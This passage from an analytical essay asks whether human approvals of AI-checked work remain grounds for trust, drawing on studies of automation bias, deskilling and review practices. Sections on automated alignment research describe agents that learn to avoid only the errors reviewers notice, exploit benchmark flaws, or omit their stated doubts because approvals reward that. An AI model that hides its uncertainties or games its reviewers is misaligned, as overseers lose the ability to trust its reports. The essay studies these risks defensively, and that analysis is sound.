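The participants weren't experts, and Recchia and colleagues warn that the bias may be weaker in people who know the subject. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study, an annotator labelled 20 numbers a second time without seeing the first labels and changed five, each time to say that the number came from the wrong source. This is slight evidence that careful people can be too generous as well.

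### Two rejections by expert reviewers

People can judge AI research well under better conditions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' results as if for a leading conference and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

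The reviewers objected to the reasoning. The agents had relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data. One agent tested a few signals from inside a model to see whether they could detect changes in the data reaching it. None worked, and the agent concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their data, so both papers might well have passed a check of their numbers.

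The reviewers seem to have judged the papers independently. They gave specific reasons and also praised the papers' strengths, including the agents' surveys of earlier research. But both papers were poor, so the study can't show how often these reviewers would have rejected good work by an AI. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge.

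The papers received mixed AI reviews. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the experts later raised, but it listed serious ones among minor ones and usually rated the papers "weak rejects". The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. The experts mainly added a sense of which faults mattered most.

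The conditions were unusually favourable. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, took days over their reviews, and hadn't just approved hundreds of sound papers. Conference reviewers have much less time, and their verdicts are less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees assessed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

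### Can well-reviewed research give a false assurance of safety?

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues give reasons to expect human review to fail on the questions that matter most. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In the plan they examine, AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next, more capable model is safe. This research produces an overall estimate of how likely it is that the new model isn't secretly pursuing its own goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the agents could produce a confident but wrong estimate even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone.

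Bowkis and colleagues start from the claim that safety conclusions require judgments that people systematically get wrong. Developers can't release a powerful model where it could do serious harm to see what happens. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how well the results predict the model's behaviour elsewhere. There is no clear standard for that judgment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that scientists have often misjudged evidence. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether.

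People may plausibly be bad at such judgments, but the evidence for a systematic error is mixed. The NeurIPS committees' disagreements show that expert reviewers are inconsistent, not that they share a bias. Adding reviewers helps if errors are random, but not if everyone errs in the same direction. Recchia and colleagues found a shared bias, but in non-experts. The expert reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study had little trouble with two weak papers, but they weren't asked to judge whether a powerful model was safe.

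If developers reward agents for research that people approve, the agents learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice but have no incentive to avoid the ones that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 kinds of error and its reviewers can spot 80 of them. If training removes those 80, the agent is much better, but the reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% to zero. People may not think to look for some of the remaining errors. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested.

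Bowkis and colleagues concede that human research also contains errors and that many of current agents' errors are easy to catch. The papers written by Kirgis and colleagues' agents support the second point, since their faults were obvious to experts. Training evidently hasn't yet removed all the obvious errors and left only hidden ones, but that could change as agents improve.

Chen and colleagues reply that their agents avoid this danger because a benchmark, "not a fallible human", decides whether a method works. The agents then have no incentive to please a reviewer, but they do have one to exploit the benchmark. Each winning method had the best score out of roughly 150, and a method that benefits from a flaw in the benchmarks is more likely to score highest. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by testing the methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The top method beat the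 untrained model on that benchmark for all ten problems, which is good evidence that the improvements were real.

Even if each study is sound, people may combine the results incorrectly. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a model is safe, and each had a 20% chance of reaching that conclusion if the model was dangerous. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten would be wrong about a dangerous model would be about 1 in 10 million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false and would make them all wrong if it were, that chance is at least 1 in 20. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be more correlated in AI research, because many of the agents are copies of the same model or learned from the same data.

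Litvak's experiment shows that AI checkers' misses can be strongly linked and that using a variety of models helps. Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors, whereas combining models from different companies raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 91. All 11 systems missed 7 in 100 errors. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. In Chen and colleagues' project, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the methods, approved the code and reviewed suspected cheating, so one blind spot could affect all three tasks.

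Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers share assumptions too, and that forecasters and safety engineers already have ways of combining related evidence. Dividing a safety assessment into smaller questions could also help if people find those questions easier to judge, but somebody would still have to decide how the answers fit together.

The last part of the argument is that mistakes may not be discovered until it is too late. In most fields, later experiments or practical failures expose errors that reviewers missed, much as angry customers would expose the fault with "VIP20". A mistake in a safety assessment might be discovered only when developers release a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated testing usually corrects errors, and that developers can safely test current models, whose bad behaviour is often easy to spot. They worry that lessons from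 these tests may not apply to models more capable than people. This seems to me the most important step, because without it the other problems would slow research but wouldn't necessarily lead to disaster.

Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) is more hopeful. It divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model lies in a test. Some resembles ordinary science, in which people interpret experiments and test their interpretations with new experiments. The rest is conceptual, and people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith expects people to be able to evaluate the first two kinds reasonably well, and hopes that AI agents working on those can develop better ways to evaluate the third.

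Chen and colleagues' project avoids much of the difficulty because it mostly involves improving numerical scores. People had to judge a few dozen benchmarks instead of 1,601 methods, and they could do it before the agents started producing results. This helps only where a good benchmark exists. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to evaluate, and that their tests are only proxies for how models behave in use. Carlsmith accepts that even a well-supported safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one assessment of risk.

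The advantage would also shrink if agents began to design the benchmarks, as Bowkis and colleagues expect. A flaw in a benchmark would affect every study that relied on it, and people would have made fewer of the judgments behind those studies.

Chen and colleagues have already tried their approach on a much more capable model, using Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model achieved 65% of the possible improvement on an AI-run audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit was a separate test for the small models but not for this one, because Sonnet 5 was working to raise the model's score on that kind of audit. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten problems, not the model's overall alignment. Someone deciding whether to release such a model would have to judge how well those ten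 scores predict its other behavior.

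## The argument that approvals lose their value as grounds for trust

A company deciding whether to release an AI model may be able to point to thousands of human approvals: code that people merged, experiments they signed off and test results they accepted. It is natural to assume that each approval adds a little to the case for trusting the model. According to the erosion argument, they can add less and less:

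1. An approval gives other people a reason to trust a piece of work only if the reviewer would probably have refused it had it been a false pass.
2. As passes accumulate, reviewers check each piece of work less.
3. People who check less lose the skill they need to check, or never gain it.
4. People cite past approvals as the tool's track record, and developers may use them to train the next system.
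5. The record of human approval therefore grows while the judgment behind it shrinks.

If reviewers were only checking less, giving them more time might get them to read closely again, but those who have lost the skill can't. A team that treats its own approvals as proof that nothing is wrong also has no reason to ask for closer reading.

Mitchell and colleagues make much the same argument about people who supervise AI agents, summarizing it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goal while judging each step the agent proposes, foreseeing its consequences, and following a plan that unfolds faster than they can read. Because most steps are fine, they fall back on quick judgments. Their knowledge also fades, since the agent does the work that would have kept it fresh. They are then poorly prepared for the rare cases where their judgment is most needed.

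Some of the evidence behind the slogan comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who oversaw AI's work. Reviewing could even be good practice for the reviewers if they found out when they were wrong.

### Was human review ever a good reason for trust?

The obvious objection to the first premise is that human review was often weak before AI. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, recalls years of reviewing code by hand in which some reviews were excellent at catching bugs, but most were about style preferences and other developers' egos. People trusted the software anyway, so perhaps their trust never depended on the approvals, and little is lost if the approvals become worthless.

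However, when a person wrote the code, at least one human had worked out what it should do before the review. A careless reviewer added little, but the change still had the author's judgment behind it. If an agent writes the discount fix and an AI reviewer passes it, the colleague who approves it may be the only person who has thought about it. A catch rate of 5% is then a bigger problem than it was when people wrote the code.

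Osmani points out that besides catching bugs, reading each other's changes taught teams how their systems fitted together, though nobody had planned it. Martin regards the loss of this learning as a real one.

The objection does limit how much value approvals can lose. If reviewers used to catch 10% of the errors that the tests missed and now catch 5%, their approvals have lost half their value, but that value was small to begin with.

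### Will people adapt?

The evidence that scrutiny falls comes mainly from Anthropic's testers, who refused fewer dangerous commands after answering many prompts, and from the GitHub reviewers who approved more of agents' pull requests as they gained experience. An optimist can reply that both groups were still learning, and that people may work out how far to trust agents as they once did with search engines.

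Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found some support for this in public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written ones. Many projects seem to have merged agents' work without review at first and then reconsidered.

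This figure shows that somebody looked, but not how closely or whether that person was an outsider. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the comparison between agents and people can reverse depending on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

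Companies may be moving in the opposite direction from open-source projects. Osmani cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, which shows that the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3% as teams used more AI. Teams with disciplined engineering practices did no better than others. Faros sells to software companies and has an interest in alarming them. Both trends could still be real, because its customers differ from open-source projects.

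Mitchell and colleagues reject the comparison with search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action partway through a long plan. They also expect agents to change too quickly for people to keep up.

Reviewers also get less feedback than people who use search engines. Even if they got more, adapting to a tool that is right 999 times in 1,000 would mostly mean checking it less. That may be sensible, but less checking is what the erosion argument predicts, so adaptation doesn't answer it.

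### Do people lose the skill to check?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can leave people unable to do the work that remains for them. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automate what they can and expect an operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may in effect be a beginner when an emergency comes, and an emergency calls for more skill than usual.

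The same applies to knowledge. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant works by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

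Bainbridge drew on earlier research and did not measure how fast reviewers lose their skill. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the system was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

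The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. Before the AI system arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

The patients may have changed as well as the doctors. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences could remain. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found before they had any AI. If the AI was helping, this drop would fit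 the later patients having fewer adenomas, but it would also fit doctors having become less attentive in general.

Two other studies found no lasting loss:

- Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Chance and differences between patients could explain both changes.
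- *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analysed 4,712 patients at a single centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. Over three years, doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline.

Doctors may gain skill over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss. Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that their result and the Polish one could both be right if the loss is temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped.

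If so, "deskilling" is probably the wrong word for what happened in Poland. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused. This explanation is closer to the second premise than the third. The finding is still bad news for reviewers of AI-checked work, who use their tools every day and so resemble the Polish doctors more than the Norwegian ones.

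The evidence that people fail to gain a skill in the first place is stronger. Anthropic ran a randomised trial, published in 2026, with 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but not its Trio library. They had 35 minutes to write two features using Trio, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then took a quiz without AI. The engineers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The assistant users finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could have been due to chance.

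The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. Anthropic suggests that the people without AI learned this skill by getting stuck and solving the problems themselves.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The four who handed over all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, almost as high as those without AI. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what the engineers would have known a year later. But Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the harm.

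Agents may leave people with even less understanding than assistants do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for playing a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. Others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent produced more accurate websites but did much worse on questions about their own code, even though they could inspect each of the agent's edits before accepting it. Those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

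With the agent, students who knew little about web programming submitted code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot. Their understanding still differed, but nobody could have told from the websites. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, similarly argues that two competitive programmers can produce the same work with AI even though one has used it to practise and the other has used it instead of practising. A manager who chooses reviewers by the quality of their AI-assisted work could easily choose badly.

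Some of the harm appears too quickly to be a loss of skill. In the second of three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant for part of a 15-minute session, and then everyone did three more problems unaided. People who had used AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the others. The AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%. The AI users had probably become less willing to make an effort. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so a reviewer with more at stake might try harder.

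Even a real loss of skill matters only if reviewers need the skill. Few programmers can read the machine code their compilers produce, and few people see this as a problem, but those programmers still understand the programs they wrote. The students who used the agent understood their programs less well, and the colleague who approves the discount fix needs that kind of understanding.

The third premise is therefore more convincing for newcomers than for experts. Experienced reviewers may keep their ability for years and could use it if given a reason. The bigger worry is Bainbridge's next generation, who will have approved a lot of code but written very little. None of these studies measured how many false passes people catch, so the size of the effect on review is unknown.

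### What a record without objections is worth

Suppose the team in the earlier example tells a customer that a person reviewed all 9,810 results that passed the tool and never objected. Ten of those results are wrong. If the reviewer has a 5% chance of catching each one, the chance of missing all ten, and so leaving a record with no objections, is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Suppose the customer initially thinks the batch is equally likely to contain no errors or ten. The table shows how much the lack of objections should reassure them, assuming the reviewer never rejects correct work and catches each error independently of the others.

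| Conditional catch rate | Chance of no objection if ten results are wrong | Customer's confidence, after no objection, that none is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 60% | 63% |
| 1% | 90% | 53% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% |

As reviewers check less, a spotless record becomes more likely but is weaker evidence that the work is sound. The customer can't see the catch rate, and if they assume a reviewer like Vera, who catches half of the false passes, they will be 99.9% sure that the batch is sound when they should be only 63% sure. They may then decide that their own staff needn't check closely either, and in a year they will have their own spotless record to show someone else.

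People don't have to misread approvals this way. Anthropic saw the high approval rate for Claude Code's prompts as a warning sign, but it was arguing for fewer prompts at the time. A company that wants to show its product is safe has an incentive to present a high approval rate as a good sign.

Approvals can also affect the next system, because developers often train AI systems on people's ratings. Mitchell and colleagues describe how, if tired users approve whatever is easy to approve, training could reward confident summaries and simple plans that a person can skim. Users would then approve the next round even less carefully, and those approvals would again count as success.

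This danger comes from approvals that depend on something other than quality. The proportion of errors alone wouldn't cause it, since ten wrong results among 9,810 approved ones would hardly affect most training. If reviewers approve a pull request faster when the agent leaves out its doubts, an agent trained on those approvals will learn to leave them out, even if almost all of its code is correct. The shop's agent might once have written "I haven't tested codes stored in capitals", but its successor would leave that out, and the colleague would lose the best clue to the fault.

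Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility rather than an observation. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. This would weaken the loop but also give people fewer chances to correct the models.

### Can failures in use replace review?

A team doesn't need approvals to establish a track record if failures show up anyway. When customers complain about "VIP20", the shop learns that its tests missed something, no matter how carelessly the colleague read the fix. If users report six of the ten wrong results within a month, the team will have a far better estimate of the tool's error rate than it could get from a reviewer who catches one false pass in twenty.

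For an online shop, this is a good answer to the fourth premise. It works when failures happen quickly, are easy to see and do little harm, and when someone counts them and traces each one to the approval that let it through. Few organisations in the LeadDev survey do this.

As Bainbridge noted, an automatic controller can also "camouflage" a developing fault by compensating for it, so that operators see nothing unusual until the problem is beyond control. A heating system with a slow leak might keep a building warm by burning more and more fuel, and the people inside would notice nothing until the system failed.

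Something similar could happen in software when agents repair each other's mistakes. Martin argues that bugs matter less than they used to, because the system that writes the code can also find and fix them without waiting for a person. That is good for customers, but people may hear about only a small share of the tool's failures. If an agent at the shop noticed the rejected codes and added a special rule for "VIP20", the complaints would stop, but the original mistake would still affect every other code in capitals.

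In alignment research, as Bowkis and colleagues warned, the first visible failure may also be the one that everybody wanted to prevent.

### When judgment moves somewhere else

In the essay, Martin also argues for ending line-by-line human review. Martin starts each project from the rule "I will not read a line of this code", but admits that it isn't yet safe to stop reading. Automated rules block the mistakes that AI typically makes, and several AI models review each change. Some are given only the change, some the whole project and some only the requirements, so that they are less likely to miss the same problems.

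Martin's remaining jobs are to write the requirements and to try out the finished program as a user would. For a service that reports live American football scores, this means asking whether the scores match the games, whether replies arrive within 200 milliseconds and whether any passwords have leaked. The agents write the tests for these questions, and Martin doesn't read them line by line either.

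If this works, the fifth premise is wrong, because human judgment has moved rather than shrunk. The Yang–Mills committee, which examined a theorem's statement, and the Anthropic researchers who inspected benchmarks are other examples. People can also read a random sample of results to learn how often a tool is wrong. An hour of any of these may do more good than an hour of skimming changes that are nearly all correct.

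But people who check specifications or benchmarks can become careless too, and their mistakes spread further. Martin says the problem of keeping requirements accurate as fast as agents work is still unsolved, and expects it to be the next bottleneck.

Martin's method would catch the faulty discount fix only if somebody thought to try a discount code stored in capitals. A person who had read the shop's source code over the years might think of it, but someone who had only written requirements might never learn that the shop stores discount codes in two ways. Moving human judgment from reviewing code to writing requirements therefore doesn't fully avoid the loss of skill, because good requirements depend partly on knowledge that people used to pick up by reading source code.

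The erosion argument shows that the number of approvals is a poor measure of how much human judgment is exercised, but it does not prove that human judgment must shrink. A team that reads no code but writes careful requirements may have better grounds for trusting its software than a team that signs off on every change.

### Better detection is not the same as grounds for trust

In Anthropic's results, the AI classifier stopped 89% of dangerous commands, and the human testers stopped far fewer. Many people would draw the simpler lesson from results like these that if machines catch more errors than people do, people should leave the checking to machines.

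A reviewer who catches hardly anything costs money and slows everyone down, so removing the reviewer makes sense for many individual checks. It can also make the record more accurate, because nobody will mistake a change that only an AI approved for one that a person has judged.

But a tool can detect more errors than people do without giving them independent grounds for trusting it. Suppose the shop buys an AI reviewer that stops 95% of faulty changes, while the colleague would stop half. If nobody has checked its verdicts against changes known from another source to be faulty, the shop has no good reason to believe the reviewer is that accurate. Suppose instead that the shop has an old test suite that stops only 60% of faults, but developers have traced every failure for years and know what kinds of fault it misses. The test suite catches fewer faults than the AI reviewer, but the shop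 has good grounds for relying on it for some kinds of change and not for others.

People need such grounds even to show that a machine is better. The 89% is informative because researchers had planted the dangerous commands and so knew the right answers without relying on the classifier. If they had used the classifier's output to decide which commands were dangerous, it would have scored 100%.

Bainbridge thought that people who monitor superior machines are in an impossible position. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. The computer works faster and takes more into account, so the operator can't follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. When the two disagree, the operator has no obvious way to tell which is right.

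Bainbridge's point is too pessimistic about much AI-checked work, because judging a result can be easier than producing it. The shop's colleague can type "VIP20" without being able to write the agent's code, and a mathematician can tell that a theorem is too weak without being able to prove a stronger one. The point applies better where people have no separate way to test the answer, which may be the case when they judge whether a very capable model is safe overall.

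Mitchell and colleagues argue against the view that better alignment will make human oversight unnecessary. They expect AI agents to keep failing, partly because the agents serve people whose needs conflict. They also doubt that training on users' preferences will solve the problem, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when such answers make them less careful. Even if a system were perfectly aligned, people would need a way to find that out, and they could not learn it from approvals they gave because earlier systems had seemed reliable.

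## Ways to keep human checking independent

A team can try to make reviewers judge for themselves and try to find out whether they do. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures for these purposes and recommend combining several. They think breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits have an advantage because these still work when reviewers are too tired to notice that their judgment has slipped. Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than reviewing AI-checked work.

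### Judging before seeing the verdict

The shop's colleague sees green ticks before reading the discount fix. The shop could hide the ticks until the colleague has recorded a verdict. This counters automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Teams that review medical research do something similar when two people decide separately whether a study qualifies before comparing notes.

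Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. In the study, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People using these designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who were shown the suggestion with an explanation. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so reviewers who can choose their own settings may well switch them off.

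Recording a first opinion doesn't stop people from abandoning it. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study gave their own probabilities first and still moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers. A team could therefore send every withdrawn refusal to a second person. The log would also show how much the ticks sway checkers. If Vera refuses 5 of the 10 false passes but withdraws 3 of those refusals once she sees the ticks, her conditional catch rate falls from 50% to 20%.

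Hiding the tool's ticks achieves little if reviewers know that only passing work reaches them. The team could send them the failed work too. In the earlier example, that would add 190 reviews, cost $9,500, and raise the share of wrong work in the queue from 0.1% to 2%. The higher share might weaken the low-prevalence effect, although the extra errors would be ones the tool can already find. The main drawback of having reviewers judge before they see the tool's result is that someone has to read everything properly without its help.

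### Planting known errors

Airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection. Software occasionally adds a picture of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a real bag, and then tells the screener it was a test. Supervisors learn how often each screener spots the fake weapons, and screeners get feedback they almost never get from real bags.

A team could do the same with AI-checked work. Suppose it mixes 100 faulty changes, all of which pass the tool, into the 9,810 results. Faults then make up about 1.1% of what reviewers see instead of 0.1%, and the extra reviews cost $5,000. Vera catches about 50 of the planted faults, which puts her catch rate between 40% and 60%. Tom catches about 5, which puts his between 2% and 11%. Ten planted faults would be enough to tell the two apart, since Vera would have a 99% chance of catching at least two and Tom would have a 9% chance.

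The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real faults remain. If Vera finds 5 real faults and half of the planted ones, there were probably about 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 real faults, so she missed about 5. Software engineers have called this method error seeding since the 1970s.

Planting errors to estimate how many real ones a reviewer missed fails if the planted errors are easier to find. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 of the 100 planted errors but only 2 of the 10 real ones. The team will calculate that there were 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 real errors and that about half an error remains, when eight actually remain.

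The best errors to plant are probably old false passes that customers or auditors discovered, such as the "VIP20" mistake put back into a similar change. AI can produce planted errors more easily, but somebody has to check them. People who examined the hardest pairs in Ebadian and colleagues' set of AI-inserted flaws found no clear flaw in about a third of them. The planted errors should also vary, since players of the airport game spotted common kinds of item and missed rare ones. But nobody can plant a kind of error that nobody has ever recognised, so a high score on planted errors would do little to address Bowkis and colleagues' worry about mistakes in safety research that all reviewers overlook.

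Reviewers need to know that they will be tested with planted faults, even if they don't know when. In 2021 the maintainers of the Linux kernel banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after its researchers sent them deliberately flawed patches without asking. Teams also need a reliable way to keep planted faults out of the product. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the scores in performance reviews. They suggest giving a reviewer who misses a planted fault a break, a different task or retraining.

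### Rewarding reviewers for errors found

Reviewers who object to good work annoy its author and lose time, but they often gain nothing by catching a false pass. If a mistaken objection costs the reviewer *F* and a correct one earns *B*, objecting is worthwhile only when the chance that the work is wrong exceeds *F*/(*B* + *F*). If *F* is $20 and *B* is zero, objecting is never worthwhile. Raising *B* to $980 with a bonus makes objecting worthwhile once that chance exceeds 2%.

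Laboratory evidence suggests that people respond to such incentives. In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) had people look for a target in cluttered scenes, and varied how often it appeared and how much people earned for finding it. People missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but larger rewards restored their performance.

Much of that improvement may come from reviewers flagging errors more readily, which would also lead them to refuse more good work. A bonus makes them better at telling good work from bad only if it persuades them to open more files or run more tests. Reviewers paid for each error may report trivial ones, or agree with an author to split the money, so somebody has to rule on every claim. Because Vera can expect only about five real catches in nearly ten thousand reviews, her bonus would depend heavily on luck unless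 planted errors counted too.

Removing bad incentives takes fewer resources. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping targets that reward volume, like those that led Robodebt staff to approve notices with little scrutiny, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit if the work is approved. Many open-source projects lack such reviewers, since the only person who examines an agent's pull request is often the developer who assigned the task.

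### Limits and rotation

A limit on how much each person reviews is meant to counter fatigue and habituation. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after half an hour's rest, so breaks can help, at least in that kind of task. If repetition alone explains why Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, ending every session early would keep the catch rate at roughly three times its late level. Even then, people would still approve five out of six dangerous commands, because a limit can't fix whatever made them careless at the start.

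Rotation can also protect skill if people spend some of the time doing the same work without AI. The colonoscopy studies don't show that experienced people need this, but Anthropic's trial with junior engineers suggests that newcomers do. The drawback is that the employer pays people to do by hand what an agent could do in minutes. Moving people between projects also means that reviewers know less about each one. A reviewer who arrived last week won't know, for example, that the shop stores some of its codes in capitals.

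A limit also forces the team to decide what nobody will read.

### Plans, specifications and doubtful cases

One option is to have people review only plans and specifications. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands, and the Yang–Mills committee caught a weak theorem without checking its proof line by line.

Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do. Automatically comparing the plan with a record of the agent's actions can catch some departures from it. One of Chen and colleagues' monitors did a similar check, comparing each program with its paper.

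Another option is to give people the cases that a cautious tool can't settle. For example, a team could use the program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built to trace numbers in AI-written papers, and have reviewers check only the results it doesn't certify. In two samples, 28% and 43% of those results were unsupported, so reviewers would hardly face the problem of errors being rare. This would reduce reviewers' work only modestly, because the program certifies so few results. Its error rate on the results it does certify is about 8%, which is far too high for work where a single error matters.

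### Auditing a random sample

Reading a random sample of passed work won't stop most false passes, but it can show whether the tool deserves trust. Under the rule Lijo used, 95% confidence takes about 3 ÷ threshold checks with no errors found. The rule comes from a formula. If a share *p* of passed work is wrong, and checkers catch every error in the work they read, the chance that *n* checks find nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a *p* of 1 in 1,000, that chance falls to 5% at *n* = 2,995, or at 5,990 if checkers catch only half of the errors.

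The team must also know what share of faults its auditors catch, which it can estimate by planting errors. If the team estimates from planted errors that auditors catch 80% of faults, it will stop after about 3,750 clean checks. But if the auditors actually catch only 20%, it needed 15,000.

An error-free sample is hard to get, even with a tool that is better than the standard requires. A tool that is wrong once in 2,000 times has half the error rate the standard allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 checks without an error. Even a tool that is wrong once in 10,000 times would fail about a quarter of the time. A team that expects to find a few errors should plan a larger sample from the start.

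| Errors the sample may contain | Perfect checks needed | Checks needed if each finds half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 12,600 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 15,500 |

The team has to choose a row before it begins. If it starts with 3,000 checks and extends the sample each time it finds an error, its chance of approving a bad tool rises above 5%. The result applies only to the work the team sampled from. After an update to the agent or the tool, the team has to restart its count.

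### A hundred times as much work

The sample size does not depend on how much work there is. Suppose the team's output grows from 9,810 passed results to 981,000.

| Measure | 9,810 passed results | 981,000 passed results |
|---|---|---|
| A person judges every result first | 9,810 reviews | 981,000 reviews |
| Nobody reviews more than 50 results per session | 197 sessions | 19,620 sessions |
| Perfect checks of a random sample, none finding an error | 3,000 reviews | 3,000 reviews |

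Reviewing everything at $50 per check would cost about $49 million. The audit's 3,000 checks would cost $150,000, or $1.5 million if the team paid ten times as much per check to make them thorough. Over 250 working days, that is 12 checks a day, few enough for auditors to take breaks, judge each result before seeing the tool's verdict, and be tested with an occasional planted error. These measures would be impractical if people had to check all the work.

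No person judges the other 978,000 results. If 1 in 981 is wrong, about 1,000 false passes go into use and the audit finds about three. The team should record the 978,000 as approved by a tool, so that nobody later counts them as human approvals. Going without human review is acceptable for discount codes. People still have to read every change that could do serious damage, which works only while there are few of them.

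The number of specifications may grow more slowly than the amount of code, since many programs share definitions. But if agents also write the specifications, people will have too many to check, as with code.

### What European law will require

The oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, including the one on awareness of automation bias, don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one covers AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

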